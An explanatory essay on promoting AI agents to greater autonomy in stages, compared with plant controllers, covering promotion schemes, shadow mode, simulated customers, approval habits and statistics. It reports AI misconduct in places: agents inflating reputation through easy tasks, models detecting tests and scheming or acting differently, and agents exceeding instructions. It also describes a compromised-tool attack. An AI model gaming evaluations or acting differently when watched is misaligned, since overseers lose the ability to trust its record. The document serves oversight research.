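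GitLab, which sells tools for software development, publishes looser advice. It applies separately to each step in a workflow, such as reviewing a code change. At first the agent suggests and a person acts. Later the agent acts with approval, and eventually it works alone within set limits while people handle exceptions. Before widening the agent's permissions for a step, a team should track how often the agent succeeds, check that the people who rely on it are comfortable, and set an explicit success rate for it to reach over enough instances. GitLab leaves the numbers to the team.

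### Reputation and evidence that can lapse

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind discuss networks in which agents delegate tasks to other agents, often ones that belong to someone else. The delegator may never have worked with the agent before, so they propose letting it check the agent's reputation, a verifiable public record of past work. Low-trust agents would face caps on the value of their transactions and mandatory oversight, while those with a strong reputation would work with little interference.

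Under one proposal, an agent would have standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, it would get access only when needed and only until the task ends, with approval from a person or a third party where appropriate. An agent that passes on part of a task could hand over only the permissions that part requires. If an agent's reputation suddenly falls, or monitoring software finds suspicious behaviour, the network would cancel active credentials throughout the chain of delegation.

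Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing the single score with signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. Their proposal resembles Weber and Taneja's, in which a good record in one skill doesn't count toward another.

An agent's record can also stop being relevant when the world changes. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, builds a whole scheme around this possibility. The person or organisation responsible for the agent (the principal) sets a ceiling on its authority. Below the ceiling, the agent's authority at any moment depends on the evidence that currently supports it. A piece of evidence $e$ counts at time $t$ only if

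$$\text{Valid}(e,t) \wedge \text{Applicable}(e,X_t),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", and $X_t$ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Shajari's example is a trading agent that testers evaluated under certain assumptions about how volatile the market would be. If the market is then severely disrupted, the test results are still valid but no longer apply. The software cuts the agent's authority, perhaps to smaller positions, perhaps to trades that a person approves, or perhaps to recommendations only. The agent has done nothing wrong and has not changed. When calm returns, or when new tests cover rough markets, its authority can grow again, up to the ceiling. Plant engineers would recognise this, since the model in an MPC is trustworthy only near the conditions of the plant test.

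Shajari also deals with actions already under way when an agent's authority shrinks. Suppose an agent places an order under version 41 of its permissions and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit, and the permissions become version 42. If the software at the end of the queue treats the order as approved, the agent has in effect used authority it no longer holds. In Shajari's proposal, that software compares the version numbers and rejects the order, which then needs fresh authorisation.

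The levels in this scheme form a partial order, meaning that some cannot be ranked against each other. For example, a change might raise the agent's trading limit but forbid it to delegate, so neither the old nor the new set of permissions is simply larger. This probably matches how companies use permissions better than four or five numbered tiers do, but it is harder to explain to the person who has to approve the change.

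### The proposals side by side

| | What gets promoted | Evidence | Who authorises | What triggers demotion | Does the grant expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | One skill | Correction rate, and a quality score if available | A person, every time | Correction rate or uncertainty above its limit | No end date |
| AWS | The whole agent | Weighted score over 50 actions | Software | Low score, low safety or a detected injection | No end date |
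| GitLab | One step in a workflow | Success rate chosen by the team | The team, at a regular review | No rule | No end date |
| Tomašev and colleagues | An agent, for a kind of task | Reputation and credentials | The delegator, sometimes with a person or third party | Sudden loss of reputation, or an anomaly | High-stakes access ends with the task |
| Shajari | An agent's set of limits | Evidence that is valid and still applies | The principal sets the ceiling, and policy decides below it | Evidence no longer supports the authority | Authority lasts as long as its evidence |
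| Zheng and colleagues | The whole application | Capability and risk assessment | Company reviewers | A new judgement when conditions change | No end date |
| Feng and colleagues | An agent in one environment | The developer's case and outside tests | A third party | A change to the agent or its environment | Lapses on such a change |

The choice of unit affects how misleading an agent's record can be. Under AWS's scheme, an agent earns its first write permissions with a record of only reading and listing, because T1 allows nothing else. Weber and Taneja avoid this by treating skills separately, but their approach requires many more records and authorisations.

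Expiry matters because permissions tend to remain after the reasons for them are gone. A plant controller's permissions don't normally expire, but operators watch the controller every shift and can switch it off when its model no longer fits the plant. If an agent works unwatched at L2 or T4 and its permissions have no end date, only the demotion rule can remove them. If the rule doesn't measure the kind of error the agent makes, the agent keeps its permissions indefinitely.

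### How far anyone has tested these schemes

Weber and Taneja piloted their quality scoring, but no skill moved up or down a level, so their promotion formula remains untested. They gave a language model 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and had a second language model grade the answers on six qualities. Answers averaged 0.717 with plain retrieval from a collection of professional documents, and 0.957 after the documents were turned into explicit guidance on method and style. The average fell to 0.930 on a new topic, mostly because the advice became less actionable, and returned to 0.957 with a different way of generating answers. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals and did not check the grades against human judgement.

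Shajari tested whether software carries out the rules correctly. In scripted trading scenarios, the software reduced and restored the agent's authority as the evidence changed, and it rejected outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker. Shajari describes the results as evidence about one implementation in one field. They do not show whether the evidence fed into such a system would predict an agent's behaviour.

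Unlike the others, ExxonMobil's two systems are in real use, but Zheng and colleagues report no error rates, incidents or comparison with another autonomy level. They show that reviewers can apply the framework but give little evidence about whether it prevents harm. AWS gives no results. GitLab describes a company whose first AI code reviewer was noisy and lost the engineers' trust. The company then tried commercial tools with a few teams, found that they caught problems people had missed, and gradually let an agent attempt fixes before a person did the final check. GitLab gives no figures, so readers can't tell what evidence justified each step. The public evidence on staged promotion is therefore much more limited for agents than for plants.

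### Official guidance

Governments have nonetheless begun to recommend staged deployment. The broadest statement is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published on 1 May with cyber security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. It advises organisations to increase an agent's access and autonomy progressively, and to evaluate the agent continuously to decide when to expand its scope or roll it back. It also tells them to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant broad or unrestricted access. Until standards mature, it advises them to prioritise containing risk and being able to reverse actions over efficiency.

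The agencies use an invented procurement agent to show the danger of granting permissions only once. An organisation gives the agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and checks those permissions only at installation. An attacker later compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's excessive privileges and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions. The agencies therefore want software to restrict an agent's permissions automatically when the agent behaves unexpectedly. They also say that an agent must not change its own privileges, and that any authority it delegates without specific approval needs an expiry time and a record of who granted it. These last requirements are stricter than those in most of the promotion schemes.

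In July, the Australian agency published further advice on agents in cyber defence. The agency wants autonomy to increase only as confidence grows and the measures for checking the agent mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) suggests widening a rollout along three lines. An organisation can start with trained or experienced users, with a short list of secure tools, or with lower-risk internal systems. Starting with certain users is unusual because it doesn't change the agent's permissions. A plant does something similar when it has veteran operators judge a new controller first.

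IMDA would require a person to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and would have organisations audit whether those approvals are still effective. It also advises against letting users give an agent more authority than they have themselves. But it accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale, which is the main practical reason for widening agents' permissions.

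Neither government document gives a number for moving up. Organisations that follow them still have to decide what counts as a good enough record.

### After an agent meets the threshold

Once a step in a workflow has met its threshold, the GitLab team regularly asks "why hasn't autonomy widened here?", and the burden of proof shifts to anyone who wants to hold the agent back.

Companies that run plants are under no such pressure. At Yokkaichi, the learning controller has operated the valves on the same column for more than four years, and nobody expects it to take over the next column just because it has done well. In the cooling-plant trials, the AI never controlled the number of chillers. Companies can leave a controller at its present stage for as long as it is worth running, though they might miss out on extra savings.

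Even so, GitLab has good reasons for its rule. Without it, a restriction can survive because nobody revisits it, and people keep approving actions they stopped examining long ago. GitLab considers such a checkpoint worse than none because it creates confidence without scrutiny. Plant engineers worry similarly about pinched controllers.

A success rate doesn't show how serious the mistakes are. If an agent handles 990 of 1,000 refunds correctly, the ten errors may all be small, or one may have sent a customer's life savings to a stranger. ExxonMobil's adviser on oil-field equipment stays at A2 because a wrong decision cannot be undone. Zheng and colleagues would consider raising it only for limited, reversible sub-tasks that software can verify, so better accuracy alone would not be enough. GitLab's question is harmless if reviewers accept "because a mistake would be permanent" as a complete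 answer. If they accept only another number, the rule will eventually push every step to full autonomy.

### Should full autonomy be a goal?

Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents at all. If they are right, a staged scheme should not end in full autonomy, and reaching that stage carefully does not make it safe. Staging might even make matters worse, because each successful stage makes the next one feel routine.

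Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because small errors can compound over many steps with nobody to correct them. They also warn that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit the user's inattention to gradually gain approval for riskier actions. The record of approvals would then look like growing trust. Tomašev and colleagues say that people would have to trust a fully autonomous agent with moral decisions, and may never choose to do so, since today's agents are poor at making them.

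Defenders of staged schemes can reply that a scheme need not end in full autonomy. In Shajari's proposal, the principal sets the ceiling, and no amount of good evidence raises it. The certificates Feng and colleagues propose set a maximum level, and a company could choose never to apply for L5. Weber and Taneja's highest level covers a single skill, under monitoring, and the system can withdraw it. On this view, the objection is a reason to set the ceiling before the first promotion, when there is no good record yet to support raising it. The ceiling then depends on the possible harm, with evidence deciding only how fast the agent approaches it. AWS's pattern has no such ceiling, because its top tier gives full access to any agent with a high enough score.

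A different reply is that full autonomy (L5) is sometimes justified. Feng and colleagues suggest it may suit an agent that works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where it cannot affect the outside world, or a task so complex that the user's interventions would introduce errors. The first case is more convincing, as long as the environment really is closed. In the second, a user who cannot follow the work well enough to help will also struggle to tell when to press the off-switch, which is the only control the user has left at L5.

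Much of this disagreement is about authority more than autonomy. Few people would object to a calculator that runs unattended. The strongest objections are to L5 agents with credentials for a bank account or a production network. A rule against that combination would still allow many unattended agents, but somebody would have to keep an up-to-date list of everything each agent can access.

### What slow stages cost

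The opposite complaint is that careful stages keep useful tools from people who need them. In *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, a FedScoop opinion piece, the consultant Gleb Tsipursky accepts that US government employees should not have to wait for approval procedures to catch up with the technology. He proposes three levels of authority. Agencies would immediately and widely deploy AI that only reads and advises. Agents that take reversible actions would get short-lived credentials and a confined workspace. Agents that can take actions such as running code in production or changing important records would first need an independent evaluation, so the strict checks would delay only the agents that could do serious damage.

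Tsipursky also argues that controls speed up adoption, because managers delegate more readily when they know the limits and can stop the system. He cites a NIST analysis in which respondents described security concerns as a barrier to using agents. His argument is plausible, but he advises organisations on adopting AI, and the respondents' concerns don't prove that a ladder would relieve them.

Google's cooling system more than doubled its savings within its original narrow range, so a controller can deliver a good deal before anyone widens its limits. Delay is also easier to recover from than many mistakes. A company that widens an agent's permissions three months late loses three months of benefit, but one that widens them too early may lose data it cannot restore. The case for delay is weaker when waiting is itself dangerous, for instance when a security hole stays open because the agent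 that found it isn't allowed to fix it.

The length of the wait also depends on how often the skill is used. With windows of 50, Weber and Taneja's formula requires at least 200 outputs before the first promotion. An agent that answers ten billing questions a day would reach that number in 20 working days. One that restores a crashed database twice a week would need almost two years, and a person would have to review every attempt. A mistake in restoring a database would also do far more harm than a wrong billing answer. A company that wants to automate such rare jobs sooner must either accept a shorter record or count the agent's success at other tasks, but counting other tasks gives up the main advantage of promoting each skill separately.

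## What can be learned before the agent acts alone?

Most of the promotion rules rely on a record the agent builds while someone else still decides what happens. Shadow mode blocks all of the new controller's actions, and advisory mode blocks those a person rejects. This prevents harm, but it also means neither mode can show what the blocked actions would have done.

### A month in shadow mode

Suppose engineers connect a new controller to a distillation column but leave the old loops in charge for a month. They find out whether the new controller receives the readings correctly, whether it finishes its calculations in time, and whether it asks for moves outside its limits. If it is a model predictive controller (MPC), they can also test its model by entering the moves the old loops made and comparing the predictions with what the column did next.

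The engineers don't find out how the column would behave with the new controller in charge, because the old controller still makes every move. Suppose a temperature rises by two degrees. The new controller would cut the steam by 5%, but the old one cuts it by 2%, and the new controller computes its next move from the result of that 2% cut. After a month, the record holds thousands of single moves, each starting from a state that the old controller produced. Each move could look reasonable in the record even if the new controller would have run the column badly. For example, the 5% cut might have cooled the column too far, and the new controller might then have added too much steam, making the column swing back and forth for hours.

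*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on training controllers from stored data, treats such training as answering "what if" questions. A new controller is useful only if it acts differently from the old one, but acting differently also takes it to different states, where a model fitted to the old states may be wrong.

### Reweighting the old controller's records

Sometimes the old records contain enough variety to estimate how another controller would have done. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records in which the old controller happened to act as the new one would. For $n$ recorded sequences of $H$ steps each, the estimated average outcome under the new controller is

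$$\hat{V}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},$$

where $G_i$ is the outcome of sequence $i$, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that a controller takes action $a$ in state $s$.

A single-step example shows how the method works. Suppose operators have met the same disturbance 100 times. They raised the reflux 20 times, which worked 18 times, and cut the steam 80 times, which worked 40 times, so they succeeded in 58% of cases. The new controller would raise the reflux 60% of the time and cut the steam 40% of the time. Each reflux record therefore gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each steam record gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The new controller's estimated success rate is (18 × 3 + 40 × 0.5)/100, or 74%.

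Now suppose the operators always cut the steam, and it worked half the time. Every record gets a weight of 0.4, and the estimate falls to 20%. No record covers the cases in which the new controller would raise the reflux, so the formula counts them all as failures. If the outcome were energy use, the formula would count those cases as using no energy, and its estimate of the new controller's energy use would be too low. Another year of records would not correct this if the operators still always cut the steam.

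Engineers often can't tell from an automatic controller's records what a different move would have done, because a simple feedback loop always makes the same move in the same circumstances. When they commission a model predictive controller (MPC), they get round this by making deliberate moves during the plant test.

Records can also mislead when they leave out the reason for an action. An operator hears a pump rattling and cuts the feed, and the pump fails an hour later. If the log doesn't mention the noise, the feed cut may appear to have caused the failure. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows more generally that when a cause like this is hidden, two systems can produce identical records and still respond differently to a new controller.

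Long sequences can make the estimate unreliable even when the old controller tried every action and the log is complete. Suppose that at each step the old controller takes the usual action 80% of the time, and the new one would take it 88% of the time. Each usual action multiplies a record's weight by 0.88/0.80 = 1.1, and each unusual action multiplies it by 0.12/0.20 = 0.6. Over 50 steps, a record with only usual actions gets a weight of $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, while a typical record, with ten unusual actions, gets about 0.27. One rare record counts as much as about 430 typical ones, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the log happens to contain it.

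A common rule of thumb divides the number of records by the average squared weight. If the steps are independent, this average is

$$\left(0.8 \times 1.1^2 + 0.2 \times 0.6^2\right)^{50} = 1.04^{50} \approx 7.1,$$

so 1,000 records are worth about 140 direct observations of the new controller. That may be enough. But if the new controller would take the usual action 95% of the time, the same 1,000 records are worth fewer than two. Importance sampling thus works best for a new controller that hardly differs from the old one, which is when a company has least need of it.

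*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the error can grow as $2^H$ in the worst case. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the long product by comparing how often the two controllers visit each state, but someone must estimate those frequencies, usually without knowing exactly how the system responds to an action. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that two popular refinements do not always reduce the variance. None of these methods can recover the effect of an action that nobody tried.

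When an AI agent takes over from a person, even the formula's denominator is a problem, because nobody knows the probability that an engineer would type a particular command. There are also countless ways to write a command or an email, so the agent's exact text may never appear in the records. A company could group similar actions together, but it would then have to decide whether deleting one folder is similar enough to deleting another.

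### Fifty steps beside an engineer

Companies are more likely to use a simpler measure, which is how often the agent agrees with the person. Suppose an engineer upgrades a database in 50 steps. Before each step, software shows the agent everything the engineer has done so far and records the command the agent would run next. The agent's command matches the engineer's 98% of the time.

If matches are independent from step to step, an agent that matches the engineer 98% of the time has a $0.98^{50}$ chance, or about 36%, of matching all 50 steps. In the other 64% of tasks, it would have departed from the engineer's choices at least once. A 99% match rate raises the chance of matching every step to 61%, and a 99.9% match rate raises it to 95%.

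Suppose the engineer makes a backup at step 20, where the agent would have gone straight to changing the tables. From then on, the record shows how the computer responded to an engineer who had made a backup and left the tables alone. To keep measuring agreement, the software has to return the agent to the engineer's path before asking it for step 21. No one will do this when the agent works alone. It will have to notice the missing backup and recover, and the shadow record contains no example of it recovering from its own mistakes.

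The 36% is a rough guide, because differences probably cluster in the harder tasks. If so, more than 36% of tasks would match throughout, and the rest would contain several differences each. Some differences may also be harmless, such as looking at two files in another order. But an agent that agrees on 49 routine steps and differs only on the backup would score very well despite a serious fault. Someone has to read the differences, because the percentage doesn't show which ones are serious.

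### Replays, sandboxes and staged writes

Before letting an agent act alone, plants learn more from a simulator, as ENEOS did, or from short live trials, as the cooling plants did. Luo and colleagues note that a physics-based model of a building takes substantial effort to create, which can be hard to justify for an older building that doesn't already have one.

Agent developers have an advantage here because they can copy software exactly. A duplicate of a code repository behaves like the original, whereas a simulated column only approximates a real one. But developers have no exact copy of the customers, colleagues and outside services the agent will also deal with.

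One cheap method is to replay past work with a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI samples recent conversations with its current model, removes the last response, and has the candidate model write a new one. Software then searches the new responses for unwanted behaviour and estimates how common each kind will be after release. If OpenAI releases the model, it runs the same measurements on real traffic to check its predictions, such as which behaviours would become more common.

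The sampled conversations contain users' real requests, which an invented test may not. And few shadow evaluations in plants include a later check against live results. But the candidate model writes only one response to a history that the older model helped to create, so the replay doesn't show where the conversation would have gone if the candidate had written the earlier responses too.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes replaying a whole task. In its "mock" mode, a new model works through an old investigation, such as the diagnosis of a database fault, and receives the tool outputs that the earlier model received. Software then compares the two models' observations, inferences and final verdicts. A company could run 50 old investigations this way before an upgrade without touching a live system. This works well if the new model makes the same tool calls, but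 if it tries to open a log that the old model never opened, there is no recorded output to return. The "live" mode repeats the original plan on the real systems, which have changed since, so a different result may come from those changes rather than from the model.

In *Safe Rollout*, the code-hosting company GitHub recommends introducing agents to its repositories in stages. A workflow starts in report-only mode, then moves to "staged" mode, in which people can preview the changes it would write. If a preview isn't enough, the next stage is "shadow evaluation", in which the agent makes changes in a temporary repository that nobody depends on. This is closer to a sandbox than to a plant's shadow mode, because the changes are real. In the final stage, the workflow writes directly to the live repository.

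GitHub recommends staged mode when the main worry is the agent's judgement, and shadow evaluation when writing its changes could go wrong. For example, an agent may correctly decide to open a ticket about a bug, but two copies running at once may open two tickets. Each decision looks fine in a preview, and the duplicate appears only when both copies write to the same place.

GitHub also recommends that teams save each prediction when the agent makes it instead of reconstructing it later from logs. It warns that not every later edit is a trustworthy correction, so teams should record who or what made each edit. For example, a second automated tool might overwrite the agent's text for reasons unrelated to quality.

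### Simulated customers and real ones

Developers often test customer-service agents by having a second language model play the customer. Two studies from 2026 compared these simulated customers with real people. Both used τ-bench, a standard test in which the agent must follow a shop's or airline's policies and make the right changes to a database.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks with one agent, and then had 31 language models play the same customers (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*). The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. A company that required 75% in simulation before going live could have approved this agent, even though its success rate with people was more than 11 points below that threshold.

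The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might open with only a first name and a request for help. About 49% of one simulator's messages were polite, compared with 15% of the people's. Simulators also worked around the agent's mistakes without complaint. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one simulator to behave more like the people in their data, it became more lifelike in some ways but less like people overall, and its success rates matched people's less closely.

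The automatic scoring was also unreliable. τ-bench passes a task if the database ends up in the expected state. When people rated their own conversations, they considered about 71% of the failed tasks successful and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement arises because an agent can correctly refuse a request that the policy forbids or solve a problem in an unexpected way.

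Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 shop tasks at six levels of difficulty, set by how often an agent succeeded with a simulated customer. These simulated success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated average, but within each level the simulated and human success rates differed by about 15 points on average. The agent succeeded with 31% of people on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with 39% on tasks it had passed 60% of the time.

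This pattern may exaggerate the simulator's faults. Each difficulty level is based on only five simulated runs, so some tasks were probably put in the "always fails" group by bad luck and would have looked easier on a second try. The comparison between dialects does not have this weakness. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator was also less accurate for the second group. An average from simulated users could therefore hide poor service to one group of customers.

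The people in both studies were paid to play customers, and they followed instructions and had no parcel of their own at stake. Both studies measure the gap between simulated customers and these participants. Any difference between the participants and real customers could add to that gap or partly cancel it.

### Agents that recognise a test

A column controller computes its move from a set of readings, and the same readings produce the same move whether they come from a simulator or the plant. A language model works from text, and the text in a test often differs from the text in real work. A simulated customer's messages may be too tidy, or a file may contain a temptation that looks planted by a safety researcher. If the model recognises the test and acts differently because of it, good sandbox results are weak evidence of how it will behave in live use.

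When asked, models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the interaction was part of an evaluation. Each model was scored by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model in the study scored higher than the company's older ones.

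Direct questions show what a model can do when prompted, which may be more than it does unprompted. Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit if the models answer honestly, but nobody has tested whether they do. They also had to take their real transcripts from public sources, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Models have also raised the possibility of a test unprompted. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. *SayDo* (2026) reports on newer models that controlled simulated robots and were given hazardous tasks. Where researchers could read their reasoning, the models suspected a test in 19% of cases that required a single answer and 6% of those where they acted over many steps. Most of the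 suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the agent does, and the evidence on this conflicts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. But the suspicion might not have caused the caution, because an obviously dangerous task could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode the model suspected a test, considered refusing, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues, who added or deleted statements of suspicion in models' reasoning and found at most small effects on the models' answers. However, Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering the internal signals associated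 with test awareness changed safety-related behaviour. A model's written suspicions may therefore be a poor guide to how much the test affects it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), distinguishes two reasons an agent may suspect it is being tested. One is the task itself, because companies don't yet give agents such high-stakes work. The other is a clue that exists only in the sandbox, such as an invented company name. If the task would arouse the same suspicion in live use, the test can still predict what the agent will do, though a suspicious agent may act recklessly because it believes nothing is real. Clues found only in the sandbox are a more serious problem for a staged rollout.

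Shadow mode on real work removes many of these clues because the requests are genuine. This helps less on a long task, where an agent may notice that its changes never appear. Developers can avoid this problem by asking for one step at a time, as OpenAI's replay does, but then they learn nothing about the later steps.

### Actions that a person let through

In advisory mode, the agent's proposals take effect when a person accepts them, so a company can now see what happens when an email reaches a customer or a changed program runs in production. It can't see what the rejected proposals would have done, and neither could ENEOS during its six months in advisory mode.

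A good reviewer can make an agent look much safer than it is. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 30 would do harm. The reviewer rejects 24 of the harmful ones and 10 harmless ones. Of the 966 actions that go ahead, 6 do harm, or about 0.6%. If the company removes the reviewer because of this record, the rate rises to 3%. A fair record has to include the rejected proposals and a judgement of what each would have done.

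The reviewer's agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement in shadow mode. In shadow mode, the engineer chooses a command without seeing the agent's, so a match means that they independently chose the same one. A reviewer sees the agent's proposal first and may accept it because it looks plausible, or because finding a better one would take time.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how people use this power. Until August 2026, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for the user's approval by default before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

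Users also require fewer approvals as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, user interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages).

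Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. This is plausible and resembles how operators supervise a plant controller. But the study covers only people who signed up since September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February was using the tool several times a day. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before then, which would raise the share of trusting users among those with the most sessions even if nobody changed their mind.

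The reasons for interrupting also matter. In Anthropic's analysis, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. A rising rate of interruption shows that people are paying some attention, but they may still fail to stop a dangerous command in time, since a command can finish before anyone reads it.

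### Competence or habit?

A 97% approval rate could equally mean that the agent nearly always proposes something sensible or that users have stopped reading the proposals. Most commands in a coding session are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve most of them.

To tell the two explanations apart, someone has to insert a proposal that the user should reject, as Weber and Taneja recommend. In a study reported by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for coding sessions and at one point replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

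The testers worked in a practice environment where their own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous request, so differences between testers or tasks may explain part of the decline. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to stop asking for approval by default. But even if users at work caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

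With reviewers like these, a company can learn almost nothing about the agent from its approval rate. Suppose they reject 2% of harmless commands because they dislike the style or want something else. If the agent never proposes anything dangerous, they approve 98% of its requests. If one command in twenty is dangerous and they catch 13.6% of those, they approve 97.4%, so the company could hardly tell a very unsafe agent from a safe one. If reviewers caught 90% of dangerous commands, approval would fall to 93.6%, and the company would have a reason to investigate.

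People are more critical when they have something worth judging. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. They may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't measure errors, but it does suggest that they read the plans. A plan appears once, in ordinary language, while a permission request may cover one line of code and follow dozens of others that afternoon. ENEOS's operators also had to type each recommendation they accepted into the DCS, whereas accepting in Claude Code takes a keystroke and rejecting means working out what to do instead.

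Users can also make habitual approval permanent. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. For 43% of users, the rule covered a programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command. These users have greatly increased the agent's autonomy without a test or review, perhaps often just to stop the approval requests.

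Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands in the study. In earlier tests that Anthropic describes, a version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, and Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems. The classifier may well be safer than an inattentive user. But in these sessions the agent has mostly left advisory mode, because people were bad at reviewing small steps, and its own record had little to do with the change.

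The company could still learn from an advisory stage by planting errors among the agent's proposals. Suppose reviewers catch 20% of the planted commands and, in the same month, reject 10 real commands that turn out to have been dangerous. If the real errors are about as easy to spot as the planted ones, the agent proposed around 50 dangerous commands and reviewers approved about 40 of them. This gives the company an estimate of the agent's own error rate, which it could not get from the approval rate. For a small sample of tasks, it could also ask the reviewer to choose an action before seeing the agent's proposal. This takes more of the reviewer's time, but it restores the independent comparison that shadow mode offered, and the chosen action still has real effects.

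## How much successful operation justifies the next stage?

Once a company can recognise its agent's failures, it has to decide how many tasks the agent must complete without one before moving to the next stage. The promotion rules described earlier set a number of tasks but don't specify the failure rate that number rules out. Engineers who assess critical software have a standard calculation for finding that rate.

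### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose an agent fails each task with probability $p$, and the outcome of one task has no bearing on the next. Its chance of completing $n$ tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The calculation looks for the failure rate at which such a record would be a one-in-twenty piece of luck:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

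The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is just under 1%. Here, "95% confidence" means that an agent that failed 1% or more of its tasks would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 without a failure.

| Tasks without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed at 100 tasks a day |
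|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Half a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 300 days |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figures for software that performs a protective function on demand, such as shutting down a reactor. For 99% confidence, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6, so supporting a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 46,000 demands without a failure. If one task has failed, the company needs about 47,000 tasks, rather than 30,000, to support the same rate at 95% confidence.

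By this standard, the published promotion rules are very lenient. AWS scores an agent on its last 50 actions, but an agent with 50 perfect actions could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%. In the earlier example of Weber and Taneja's formula, the billing agent qualified with 2 corrections in 50 answers, which puts the upper limit on its correction rate at about 12%.

Another weakness of rules based only on the latest tasks is that an agent can pass them through repeated attempts. Suppose a company restarts the count after each failure and promotes the agent once it completes 300 tasks in a row. An agent that fails 1% of its tasks would pass a single 300-task trial one time in twenty. If it can keep trying, it will certainly pass eventually, after about 1,900 tasks on average.

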